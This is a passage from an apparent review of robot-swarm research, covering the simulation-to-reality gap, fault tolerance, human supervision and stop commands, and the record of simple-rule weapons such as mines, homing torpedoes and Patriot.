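People wrote Chocolate's modules, but a search program selects, connects and tunes them for each mission, so its success is not purely evidence for hand-written rules over learned ones. To test how much this automatic step matters, Salman and colleagues asked ten people, from bachelor's students to postdoctoral researchers, to build state machines from the same modules as Habanero, a relative of Chocolate that can use the magenta trails. Each person had four hours per mission, a visual editor and the same simulator.

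On the real robots, Habanero did significantly better than the human designers in three of the four missions and about equally well in the fourth. In the aggregation mission, the two had been equal in simulation, but the real robots running the human designs marked the floor continuously, got trapped where their own marks built up, and formed separate clusters. Habanero's robots marked the floor only briefly and kept looking for other robots' marks. Across all four missions, the human designs still did better than the evolved network. The results therefore support using a restricted set of building blocks, whether a person or a program combines them. Experts given more than four hours might have matched Habanero.

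The type of structure seems to matter less than the restriction. *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees* (Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues, 2020) used Chocolate's modules in behaviour trees, which are branching lists of checks and actions that the robot runs through ten times a second. In foraging and aggregation, the trees lost about as little performance on real robots as Chocolate's state machines did. EvoStick's networks did best at aggregation in simulation and worst on the robots, so an engineer who relied on simulation would have chosen the worst controller. Even so, no method, including those with a smaller reality gap, got the 20 real robots to agree on one of the two black areas.

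The reality gap also depends on the robot. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues, 2023) compared Chocolate and EvoStick on swarms of three e-pucks and swarms of three Mercators, which are about three times as large. Chocolate's controllers worked satisfactorily on both types of robot, while EvoStick's usually failed to reproduce their simulated behaviour on either. In simulation, EvoStick did better with e-pucks, the robots it was developed for, but in reality it did better with Mercators, which surprised the researchers. A reality gap measured on one model of drone may therefore be a poor guide to the gap on another.

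All four studies come from IRIDIA, the laboratory in Brussels behind Chocolate, so the result needs independent confirmation. The comparison may also favour Chocolate, because people who knew the e-puck wrote Chocolate's modules, while the networks started without that knowledge. Hasselmann and colleagues suggest that restricting the networks in other ways, for example by ending their training early, might reduce overfitting. Kuckling (2023), in *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, points out that ready-made modules also have drawbacks, because someone has to write them and a swarm can only carry out missions that they allow.

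### Aggregation without computation

Controllers much simpler than Chocolate's can work on real robots. One is the clustering controller with a binary sensor and four wheel speeds, for which mathematicians have proofs only in special cases. Gauci, Chen and colleagues tested it in 30 trials with 40 e-pucks (*Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*). The robots started at random points in a 4 by 2.25 metre arena and had 15 minutes to gather.

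In 27 of 30 trials, all 40 robots formed a single cluster. In two trials one robot was left out, and in one trial the swarm split into groups of 25 and 15. On average, 98.6% of the robots ended up in the largest cluster. In simulations, every swarm of 100 to 1,000 robots had formed a single cluster, which suggested a result like this but not the split. When the researchers restarted the robots after that trial, the two groups merged in about three minutes.

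Gauci and colleagues could predict that the robots would gather, but not where or by what route. In the trials, small clusters formed first and then moved towards one another. Robots at the edge of a cluster often shifted to another part of the edge, and many such shifts moved the whole cluster, which the researchers compare to convection. They had no rigorous analysis of this for more than two moving robots, so they relied on repeated trials to predict how the group would behave.

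The sensor output only one bit, but it depended on a camera and on the colors of the robots and the arena. Each robot's camera checked a column of 15 pixels and reported another robot if any of them was darker than a set threshold. This worked because the robots had black skirts and the walls were white. In simulation, the controller tolerated random sensor errors well, as long as the rates of missed robots and false detections added up to less than about 60%. A dark object left in the arena would instead cause a systematic error, because every robot facing it would always detect it as another robot.

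Aggregation also depends on the sensor's range. Gauci and colleagues proved that no controller of this type can guarantee aggregation if the range is limited. In simulations with 100 robots, reducing the range to 30% of the greatest possible starting distance made almost no difference. At 10%, the robots ended up nearly as scattered as they had begun. The real sensor was reliable up to about 1.5 metres, roughly a third of the arena's diagonal, so the same robots might well have failed to gather in a much larger arena.

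In an earlier experiment, Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Evolving aggregation behaviours in multi-robot systems with binary sensors*, tested two controllers on 20 e-pucks, one of them an evolved recurrent neural network, which has memory. Over 60 trials, between 86% and 89% of the robots gathered in one cluster within ten minutes, depending on the controller. A learned network can therefore transfer to real robots when its input is a single bit. Gauci and colleagues argue that a controller that extracts few features from its surroundings is easier to move from simulation to reality, presumably because it depends on fewer details that could be inaccurate in the simulation.

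### Small controllers in a poor simulator

Very simple controllers can still fail badly if engineers choose them with an inaccurate simulator. In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) worked with eight small wheeled robots whose controllers also consisted of four numbers and used a binary sensor. A program searched for controllers that produced new group patterns in simulation. It used a neural network to compare videos of the patterns, but the network did not control the robots.

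The researchers had first calibrated the simulator against the real robots. They adjusted the friction in collisions until the simulation looked right, and reduced the top speed from 20 to 9 centimetres per second because faster robots often failed to detect one another. The robots' original infrared sensor missed half of all robots at 25 centimetres, so they replaced it with a laser sensor that worked up to 2 metres. For comparison, they ran another search in the original simulator with almost none of these corrections.

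| Simulator | Controllers tested on robots | Pattern appeared at the first attempt | Pattern appeared within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 30 | 20 | 27 |
| Original | 18 | 4 | 5 |

The original simulator also produced two patterns that the real robots never achieved. In one, the simulated robots slid along the walls, but friction prevented the real robots from doing so. In the other, the simulated robots circled in a loose crowd, often collided head-on and then slipped past each other, which the real robots could not do.

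These results complicate the explanation for Chocolate's success. A controller with four numbers has far fewer possible settings than a network with 50 weights, yet most of the controllers from the uncalibrated simulator failed. A small design space leaves less room for overfitting, but a search can still select the few controllers that depend on the simulator's errors.

Even with the calibrated simulator, one attempt in three did not produce the predicted pattern. Seven of the 30 controllers produced their pattern only at the second or third attempt, although Mattson and colleagues had changed neither the controller nor the planned starting positions between attempts. They counted an attempt as a success if the overall pattern appeared, and did not measure how closely each robot followed its simulated path, so their study directly tests predictions of the group's behavior.

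### Learned controllers that transfer to drones

Since 2021, researchers have trained neural networks that work on real drones without further adjustment. In *Back to Newton's Laws*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this for a group of six drones, using a simulator with differentiable physics. The simulator's equations are smooth, so the training program can calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect a drone's later positions. If a simulated drone passes too close to a pillar, the program traces the error back through each time step to the commands that caused it and the weights that produced those commands, then adjusts all the weights at once to reduce the error.

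The training penalised deviating from the desired speed, approaching obstacles and accelerating abruptly. The simulator was crude, treating each drone as a point with mass in a space filled with planes, boxes, cylinders and spheres. However, the researchers had tuned its control delay, response and air resistance to match the real drone. The network chose only the thrust, and a conventional flight controller carried it out.

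The six drones flew through narrow gates and around moving obstacles, each using its own depth camera and without communicating with the others. A single drone with a network trained this way reached 20 metres per second in a forest, twice the speed of an earlier learned system. It succeeded in 90% of navigation tests in complex environments, compared with 60% for the previous best method. The network ran on a $21 computer, so learned flight no longer requires an expensive processor.

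In the group flights, drones also waited for one another and followed one another through gates, although the training had not rewarded cooperation. This emergent behaviour was useful, but nobody had specified when a drone should wait. People could discover when it would only by running the swarm, as with the clusters that Gauci's robots formed. Successful transfer to real drones shows that the simulator was good enough for the task, but not that people could have predicted the behaviour from the controller.

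Work from 2026 extends these results, though often with small tests. *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* demonstrates four-legged robots with depth cameras moving through crowded spaces without communication, central planning or hand-designed coordination rules. The researchers trained the network with simplified physics but simulated the robots' movements with a more realistic model.

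*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) reports tests of a single drone in a second, more realistic simulator and then in reality. Over 100 simulated flights, the deepest intrusion into an obstacle's space averaged 18.8 millimetres in the second simulator, up from 0.1 in the first, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. The real drone had no intrusions, but it flew only a tenth of the test cases. If that means ten flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. A motion-capture system, which would not be available on a battlefield, helped to track the drone's position.

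Transfer from simulation to real drones still takes considerable work. *E2E-Fly* (2026), which describes a system for training and testing flight controllers on two types of drone, lists inaccurate simulated physics and unmodelled sensor errors among the remaining difficulties. Its solution includes measuring the drone's properties, varying the simulated conditions, and compensating for delays and noise.

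For larger teams, some of the newest evidence still comes only from simulation. In *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team*, Mednikov and Gal (2026) trained teams of three to 18 drones in a fast, simplified simulator and tested them in a more accurate one. They corrected the simplified simulator with data from single-drone flights in the accurate one. The corrected version gave better results in all 24 combinations of task and team size. Because the correction is based on one drone, it leaves out forces between drones, such as the push of air from one drone onto another below it.

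The 2021 finding therefore holds for the methods that Hasselmann and colleagues tested, but not for learned control in general. Engineers can reduce the reality gap by restricting the controller or by matching the simulator more closely to the machine. None of these studies compared a modern learned controller with a small state machine on the same drones, so they cannot show which controller people would predict more accurately. Reports of successful flights may also give too favourable an impression, because researchers have less reason to publish controllers that crashed.

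### How one damaged robot can hold back a swarm

A simple rule may work well until one robot breaks down. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield studied ten e-puck robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. If a robot had not needed to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds, it turned towards its estimate of the swarm's centre. Robots that received the beacon's signal directly kept slightly more distance from their neighbours than robots that were blocked from it by others. Together, these rules moved the swarm towards the beacon, although no robot could sense the beacon's direction. This worked only with at least five robots.

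The researchers then caused different failures and measured how long the rest of the swarm took to leave the failed robots behind. They ran each case ten times:

| Failure | Average time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass the same point) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
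| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds, but only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

A robot that fails completely is just an obstacle, but one that loses only its motors keeps sending the infrared signal by which the robots recognise one another, so its neighbours keep turning back towards it. Bjerknes and Winfield describe such a robot as an anchor. When the motors of two robots had failed, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with them, even in the runs that succeeded.

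In Bjerknes and Winfield's model, this swarm becomes less reliable as it grows, although people often assume that spare robots make a larger swarm more reliable. A larger swarm is wider and moves more slowly, so it takes longer to get away from a failed robot. The time grows by about 88 seconds per robot, from about 15 minutes for 10 robots to about 59 minutes for 40. If each robot fails on average once every eight hours, a swarm of 40 has a failure about every 12 minutes, so between four and five robots would fail, on average, in the time the swarm needs to escape from one. The model assumes that the swarm can cope with no more than four failed robots, so the reliability of a 40-robot swarm is only about 0.5.

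The exact figure is uncertain because this calculation treats every failure as the worst type and extrapolates from experiments with ten robots. If each robot failed only once every 24 hours, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 would grow from 20 robots to 70. Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need a way to detect faulty members and limit their influence, much as an immune system does. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) and *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms* still treat partly failed robots as a serious problem, and both cite earlier findings that swarms need active fault tolerance.

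The effect depends on how the robots influence one another. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* describes small boats whose motors often stopped for a while, which left a boat motionless or moving in circles. The simulations used to evolve the controllers had not included these faults, but the swarm's overall performance did not suffer much. Kuckling lists this project as one in which evolved neural networks controlled five to ten real boats in tasks such as homing, dispersing and monitoring an area. The project is an exception to both the poor results of evolved networks in Brussels and the anchoring effect. But the boats' faults were temporary, and the researchers had not yet tested different faults systematically.

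An enemy could try to create an anchor. Bjerknes and Winfield's robots recognised one another by infrared light that flashed 80 times a second, so a stationary lamp flashing at the same rate could have attracted them, just as the decoy draws in agents following the averaging rule. Adding more robots would not remove this weakness, because they would all respond to the same signal.

### Performance and predictability

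Most of these experiments measure how well a swarm performs, and researchers treat a small drop in performance from simulation to reality as a sign of predictability. However, Hasselmann and colleagues' random walk had the most predictable score of their methods but was almost useless for the missions. A swarm that does much better than expected is also unpredictable, even though its score has not dropped. In a more direct test, people would predict what the swarm will do, and researchers would count how often they were right. Mattson and colleagues came close to this with their patterns, but they did not test whether anyone other than the designers could make such predictions. Experiments with operators could test this.

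The number of trials limits what researchers can conclude about rare failures. Gauci and colleagues saw one split in 30 trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one trial in 1,000 ends in a split, they would need about 3,000 trials with no splits. At 15 minutes per trial, that is about 750 hours of testing for one swarm size in one arena.

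The test conditions were also much easier than those of a military mission. Most of the swarms moved on flat floors in small indoor arenas, often under controlled lighting, and people sometimes helped the robots. Ligot and colleagues set robots upright when they tipped over, and Gauci and colleagues sent the start signal again when a robot stopped. In 2023, Kuckling wrote that no real-world application of swarm robotics existed yet.

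None of the experiments included an opponent who tried to deceive the robots, and the robots recognised their goals by simple cues such as a black floor or a coloured light. When a robot went to the wrong place, the swarm lost points. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how individual robots and groups behave, but almost none about who or what an armed swarm would harm.

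## Experiments with people supervising swarms

The operator who supervises a swarm usually did not design it. Operators typically work from a screen, with incomplete and sometimes outdated information, and have to decide quickly whether to intervene. Researchers have studied how people do this mostly by having volunteers watch or steer simulated swarms, and occasionally in field exercises. Many of the simulated swarms followed short hand-written rules, so the results help show whether such rules make a swarm easier to predict for people who see only the group's behaviour.

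### Who coordinates the swarm

How far a person can control a swarm depends partly on how its members coordinate. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, distinguishes four structures:

| Structure | How the machines get their tasks |
|---|---|
| Centralised control | One leader commands every machine |
| Hierarchical coordination | Leaders pass tasks down through several layers |
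| Coordination by consensus | The machines decide together, for example by voting or an auction |
| Emergent coordination | Each machine responds to the machines around it |

Many roboticists would not call a centrally planned group a swarm, but Verbruggen includes such groups because policy debates usually do. A central planner quickly finds a good enough solution, and people can more easily plan the group's behaviour in advance, but the group is vulnerable to the loss of its leader. Swarms that coordinate by consensus or emergence have no single point of failure and need less bandwidth, so they resist jamming better. They are also less predictable, because each machine acts on local information.

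Armed forces therefore have the most reason to choose a decentralised swarm where they expect jamming. An operator's corrections are also least likely to arrive there, so the less predictable kind of swarm will be the hardest for people to correct.

Verbruggen adds that cheap, simple machines can be harder for people to control because they have weaker sensors, radios and processors, since better ones would add weight and cost. A drone with a poor camera and a short-range radio can send its operator little information about its surroundings, even if an engineer can read its whole program in a minute. This weakens the argument that simplicity makes drones easier to control, although a simple controller can also run on a drone with good sensors and a good radio.

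### Ways of commanding a swarm

The most direct method is for the operator to choose among preset behaviours, such as "search this area" or "return". The US Naval Postgraduate School has been developing "playbooks" of such tactics, and Verbruggen expects them to be the most common method on the battlefield. Engineers can test each tactic beforehand. But a playbook contains only the tactics its designers thought of, and these may not suit the operator's situation.

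An operator can also change a parameter, such as the minimum distance between drones. The effect on the group is hard to predict because it depends on many interactions, so engineers mostly set parameters during development. The same settings can also produce more than one group pattern.

Another option is to steer a few leaders and let the other machines respond to them. Continuous steering requires a fast link and up-to-date information about the swarm, and it becomes harder as the swarm grows. Operators can also alter the environment, usually with software. For example, a virtual "pheromone" can mark an area as worth exploring, and a simulated predator can drive machines away. Verbruggen considers this method less suitable for novices, because they need to know how the swarm will respond.

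Some researchers let people state a goal for the whole group instead. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system in which the user draws on a touchscreen to show how the robots should be distributed over an area. The system sends this target to every robot, and the swarm converges on it. Brown, Kerman and Goodrich, in *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, similarly propose that people manage a swarm's attractors, the group patterns into which it tends to settle, instead of individual robots. These commands work for any number of robots, but they don't specify which robot goes where or by what route.

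### Recognising a behaviour and predicting its result

Walker (2017) tested recognition and prediction separately in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*. For the recognition test, 72 people watched 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots. Some of the robots gathered, flocked or spread out, while the rest moved at random. After a viewer named a behaviour correctly, half as many robots performed it in the next video of that behaviour. On average, people could still recognise a behaviour when about 85% of the robots were moving at random, although lucky guesses may have raised this figure.

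They did worst on videos in which every robot moved at random, so they sometimes saw a pattern that was not there. An operator who makes this mistake might believe that a swarm is carrying out a command when its movement has become disordered.

For the prediction test, 26 people watched 256 robots for 30 seconds and drew the area that they expected the swarm to occupy at the end. They could revise their drawing as often as they liked. Walker scored each drawing by dividing the overlap between the drawn and actual areas by the total area that the two covered together:

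| Behaviour | All predictions | Predictions in the first 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading out | 65.8% | 63.1% |
| Gathering | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| Flocking | 40.0% | 25.4% |

This is a strict measure. If the real swarm fills a square 10 metres wide and someone draws a square of the same size 4.3 metres to one side, the score is only 40%. Even so, people who could watch every robot made large errors in predicting where a flock would be less than half a minute later, even though the rules for all three behaviours fit into a few short equations. Gathering was the easiest behaviour to recognise but much harder to predict than spreading out, so an operator who can name what a swarm is doing may still not know where it will end up.

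The display also affected how accurate people's predictions were. People did about as well when two ellipses and a cross summarised the swarm's position (51.2%) as when the display showed every robot (50.5%). They did worse when they saw only a small set of leader robots (45.5% or 46.9%, depending on how the software chose the leaders). A well-chosen summary can therefore save bandwidth without making predictions less accurate.

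In *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms* (2023), people watched a swarm move on a screen until it disappeared, then clicked to estimate its further movement. They underestimated how much time had passed and were less accurate when the swarm's path was complicated. Changing how the swarm was controlled had little effect on how they perceived it.

### Commanding too soon

A command can do harm if it arrives while a swarm is still responding to an earlier one. Take the three agents from the averaging example, which start at 0, 1 and 2 and move at each step to the average position of all agents within distance 1. Left alone, they meet at 1. Suppose an operator wants the group further to the right and orders the right-hand agent to move 0.4 in that direction:

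| | Command at once | Command after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the command | 0, 1, 2 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
| After the command | 0, 1, 2.4 | 0.5, 1, 1.9 |
| Final positions | 0.5, 0.5, 2.4 | all at about 1.11 |

If the operator gives the command at once, the group splits permanently, but the same command given one step later moves the whole group to the right. Researchers call this benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while "neglect benevolence".

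*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment with 21 people that looked for the effect. Each person guided 40 simulated robots around an area 100 metres square that contained 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at the same time, so the swarm had to stay together. Whenever the operator sent a new heading, each robot received it with a random error in angle. The robots gradually came into agreement by averaging their headings with those of their neighbours every two seconds, but the next command introduced errors again.

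| Condition | Targets found | Commands sent |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 |
| 10-second delay in each direction | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Same delay, with a predictive display | 18.9 | 18.9 |

When there was a delay, people sent fewer commands and the robots stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues count this as support for neglect benevolence, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not assign different waiting times and the better-connected swarms did not find more targets.

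The predictive display showed where each robot would be up to 20 seconds later if it kept its speed and heading. It removed most of the harm from the delay. Such a display does not require the robots to follow simple rules, because software can also run a learned controller forward in simulation. But the forecast will be wrong if the robots meet something the software does not know about.

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines neglect benevolence and proves that it exists in a class of linear systems. It also presents an algorithm that calculates the best moment for a command. People have a limited ability to estimate that moment, so the paper suggests that software should help them.

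*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people could also learn with practice to approximate the best time to change a swarm's shape. Displays showing the robots' progress towards agreement could improve people's performance. However, an operator in combat may not have time to wait for the best moment, and leaving a swarm alone is dangerous if it is about to attack the wrong people.

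### Swarm size and type of controller

A large swarm can be almost as easy to steer as a small one if a single command moves every member. In *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (2017), online volunteers used one to 500 simulated particles to push an object through an S-shaped maze. The total force was the same for any number of particles. People were fastest with about 130 particles, and completion time increased only gradually between 50 and 500.

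In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people had to keep track of individual drones. They watched seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones, in four colours, following a standard flocking rule. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7.

Hunt and colleagues studied how people respond when a swarm changes size, as it would if drones failed or joined during a mission. People tended to report a higher workload when a clip showed two fewer drones than the previous one, and a lower workload when it showed two more, compared with when the number stayed the same. These effects disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but accuracy then fell after an increase and rose after a decrease. The two studies were small, with 16 and 18 people, and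 the researchers describe patterns in the averages without reporting significance tests. They note that software could report a missing drone automatically, so they used the task only to measure how well people keep track of a swarm.

We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares how well operators understand hand-written and learned swarm controllers. Such a study would need to use the same task and display for both types. The type of controller might make no difference to someone who sees only symbols moving on a map. Short rules could still help if operators learned them in training and used them to predict what the swarm would do next.

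### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The most realistic evidence comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme to develop swarms for fighting in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers its question with a plain "Yes". It studied two commanders who took turns running a swarm of small ground vehicles and drones at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021.

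The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the training site as a three-dimensional map. At the start of a mission, the commander loaded a plan the team had prepared, then triggered each phase when conditions seemed right. The commander could also order other tactics, such as surveying a building. A central program called the dispatcher then chose suitable vehicles, and each vehicle planned its own route. This arrangement is closer to Verbruggen's centralised control than to emergent coordination, so the study does not show that one person can supervise an insect-like swarm.

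During 12 shifts, the researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Only 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) reached that level, but a low overall rate can hide overload at the moments when a commander most needs to think clearly. On a day when the team had to launch as many vehicles as possible in front of visitors, 70 of the 432 estimates (16%) in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and occurred while the communications system kept failing.

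The workload figures are also uncertain. The headset had no eye tracker, so the estimates of visual workload came from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter often failed, and speech data were missing for some shifts. Stress appears to have inflated the estimates of physical workload. The true share of overload could therefore be higher or lower than 3.1%. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017, so new operators might well have found the work harder.

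On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over a two-hour shift, though not necessarily all at once, and many had to return for new batteries. At least 12 of the vehicles were simulated, because the team had only 91 real ones available.

The commander also had a lot of help from people who changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and passed on instructions. Another account of OFFSET, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divides the human team into five roles, and its swarm commander sets objectives without directly commanding the swarm. Claims that one soldier controls 200 drones may also leave out other people who are involved.

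Both commanders found it much harder to select individual vehicles than to let the dispatcher choose. One described being "stuck in the mud" when automatic selection was unreliable. In one shift, a commander had to launch only the simulated drones from a staging area that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander of an armed swarm would face a similar task if they had to hold back a few drones while the rest carried on.

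### Why a stop command may fail

Walker and colleagues' simulation and the OFFSET system both had a stop command, but neither study measured how reliably it could halt a whole swarm. There are several reasons to expect that such a command may not stop every drone.

The command may arrive too late. With the 10-second delay in Walker and colleagues' experiment, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 200 metres before it received the order. The operator's information about the swarm may also be out of date. One OFFSET commander recalled a period when the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute old, and described the team as "flying blind". A drone at the same speed would travel 600 metres in half a minute.

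These problems combined in another OFFSET shift. The commander launched a group of drones in strong wind at 13:31, and some began to fall almost immediately. The control system was not receiving the vehicles' positions, and the commander could not issue orders until it did. The commander started to recall the drones at 13:37.

A stop command may also reach only part of the swarm. The OFFSET vehicles needed a clear line of sight to a base station, and they lost contact inside buildings. In Walker's simulated swarms, some robots were at times out of range of every leader that could relay a command. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 95% chance of receiving a message, independently of the others. On average five will miss it, and the chance that all 100 receive it is only 0.6%. If the operator sends it three times, the chance that every drone receives it at least once rises to 98.8%, provided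 each attempt is independent. Repetition helps much less if the same building or jammer blocks the same drones every time.

Stopping some of the drones can affect the others. In Bjerknes and Winfield's experiments, a robot that could no longer move but kept signalling held back its neighbours. A drone that obeys an order to hover could do the same if the rest of the swarm did not receive the order. Drones that hover or return together may also block one another, as often happened during large launches in OFFSET. An aeroplane-like drone cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers have to define "stop" as circling, landing or flying away. Verbruggen cites researchers who warn that aborting a mission may be difficult once a swarm starts to act dangerously.

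Designers must also decide what a drone does when it loses contact. If it breaks off its attack, an enemy can defeat the swarm by jamming it. If it continues, jamming prevents the operator from calling off a mistaken attack. Time and area limits that each drone enforces itself avoid part of this problem because they do not depend on a message getting through, but they cannot respond to what the operator learns after launch, such as the arrival of civilians.

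### Supervising movement and judging targets

Most people in these experiments decided where robots should go or reported what they saw. For example, participants in *From One to Many* (2024) used a single button to try to keep as many as 15 randomly wandering robots inside an area of 2.2 by 1.6 metres. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) analyses what an operator needs to know to bring a swarm to a target in time, including the positions of the robots and the target, the robots' speed and direction, and the time remaining, none of which establishes whether the target is lawful.

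In the OFFSET missions, printed tags represented mock enemies and non-combatants. When a vehicle's camera read a tag, the software looked up the tag's number in a table listing what each one stood for. Real people and vehicles carry no such tags. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the commander's workload might increase if a recognition system made more errors or reported confidence levels.

The OFFSET team tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Even with perfect pictures, a commander would have little time to check each target. If 20 drones each proposed a target within the same minute, checking them one at a time would leave three seconds for each.

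The commander would also depend on software that filters, combines, scores and ranks information before a swarm operator sees it (Longo, 2026, *Crisis Governance at the Joints*). If the software mislabels a civilian vehicle as military, the operator may steer the swarm exactly as intended and still attack the wrong target. Workload measurements might not reveal this problem, because an operator who approves every suggestion without checking it has very little to do.

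## Autonomous weapons and drone swarms in use

Armed forces have used weapons with very simple controllers for more than a century. A landmine, a homing torpedo or a radar-seeking munition reacts to one or two measurements and has little or no memory. Lawyers disagree about whether all of these count as autonomous weapon systems, but each works alone after people deploy it and determines the moment of attack and often the victim. Their history is the longest record of how weapons controlled by short, readable rules behave in use.

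### Mines

An ordinary anti-personnel mine explodes when enough weight presses on it, so its whole controller is one threshold. Engineers can test a sample from each batch, measure the weight that sets it off and estimate how many will fail. Even though they understand the mechanism completely, nobody knows who the victim will be, because the mine reacts the same way to a soldier, a farmer or a child.

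*Landmine Monitor 2024*, a yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, counted at least 5,757 deaths and injuries from mines and explosive remnants of war in 2023. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties whose status was known. The total includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs as well as mines, and many casualties go unrecorded.

An officer who lays mines in front of a trench may be right that only enemy soldiers will cross that ground in the coming week. But the mines can still explode under anyone who steps on them years later, after the front has moved and families have returned to their fields. Armies can reduce the harm by fencing and marking minefields, or by using mines that destroy or disable themselves after a set period, though neither measure enables a mine to distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

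Sea mines show how an enemy can exploit a predictable mechanism. The mines that German aircraft dropped off the British coast in 1939 reacted to the magnetism of a ship's steel hull. On 23 November the British recovered one intact from the mud near Shoeburyness and worked out how its trigger worked. The Royal Navy then reduced its ships' magnetism by running electric current through cables around their hulls. Later mines were harder to defeat because they combined several cues, but a cargo ship can still produce much the same readings as a warship.

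### Torpedoes and radar-seeking munitions

In September 1943 German submarines began to attack convoy escorts with the T5, a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. The crew chose when and in which direction to fire, and the torpedo then steered itself. Allied ships soon towed noise-makers to draw it away, much as a decoy draws in agents that follow the averaging rule. The torpedo could also home in on the submarine that had fired it, so German crews dived and went silent after a launch.

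The T5 torpedo was no better than a mine at distinguishing a warship from a hospital ship. But its effects were easier to foresee, because it ran for only a few minutes and a few kilometres, in water where the crew had just observed the ships. A mine with an equally simple trigger may remain active for decades.

Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the 1990s, comes closer to a modern autonomous drone. Operators launch it towards an area, where it circles for hours and searches for radar signals that match a stored list. If it detects one, it dives at the source. An engineer who knows the list can predict which signals it will attack. But a radar next to a hospital sends out the same signal as one in an empty desert, so predicting the effects also depends on what people know about the area and whether anything changes during the flight. The public record of Harpy's use in combat is limited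 and does not include counts of launches, misses or mistaken attacks.

A weapon of this type can hit the wrong radar without malfunctioning. On 24 March 2003, a US F-16 pilot in Iraq fired a radar-homing missile at a radar that had locked on to the aircraft. The missile hit the radar, which belonged to an American Patriot air-defence battery. Nobody was hurt. This was not an autonomous attack, because the pilot chose to fire, but the missile could not correct the pilot's mistake because it homed on radar signals without distinguishing friendly radars from enemy ones.

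### Patriot and the limits of written rules

Patriot's software sorts objects in the air by written rules about features such as speed, height and flight path. It also sends a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. In one mode operators approve each launch, and in another the system fires unless they stop it.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft's flight path matched the classification rule, and its identification equipment had probably failed. The rule covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, and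 its crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited.

Ten days later Patriot operators mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and killed its pilot.

An engineer who knew the rule could have predicted the Tornado's classification from its flight path and missing reply. To foresee the accident, someone also had to expect a friendly aircraft to return on that path with faulty equipment. The crew had a minute to act and no one to ask, so a readable rule did not help them.

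The number of friendly aircraft mattered as well. A US Defense Science Board task force noted in 2005 that Patriot batteries had engaged nine enemy missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose that the batteries saw every flight and misclassified only one in 10,000 as a missile:

| | Real missiles | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
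| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | about 4 | 31% |
| A war with 900 enemy missiles and as many friendly flights | 900 | about 4 | 0.5% |

The rule and its error rate are the same in both rows. An operator who trusted every alarm would rarely be wrong in the larger war, but would be wrong almost a third of the time in Iraq. Batteries had relied heavily on automatic operation, and the task force recommended that operators take a larger part in running them.

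People do not always correct a machine's errors, and they may add their own. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

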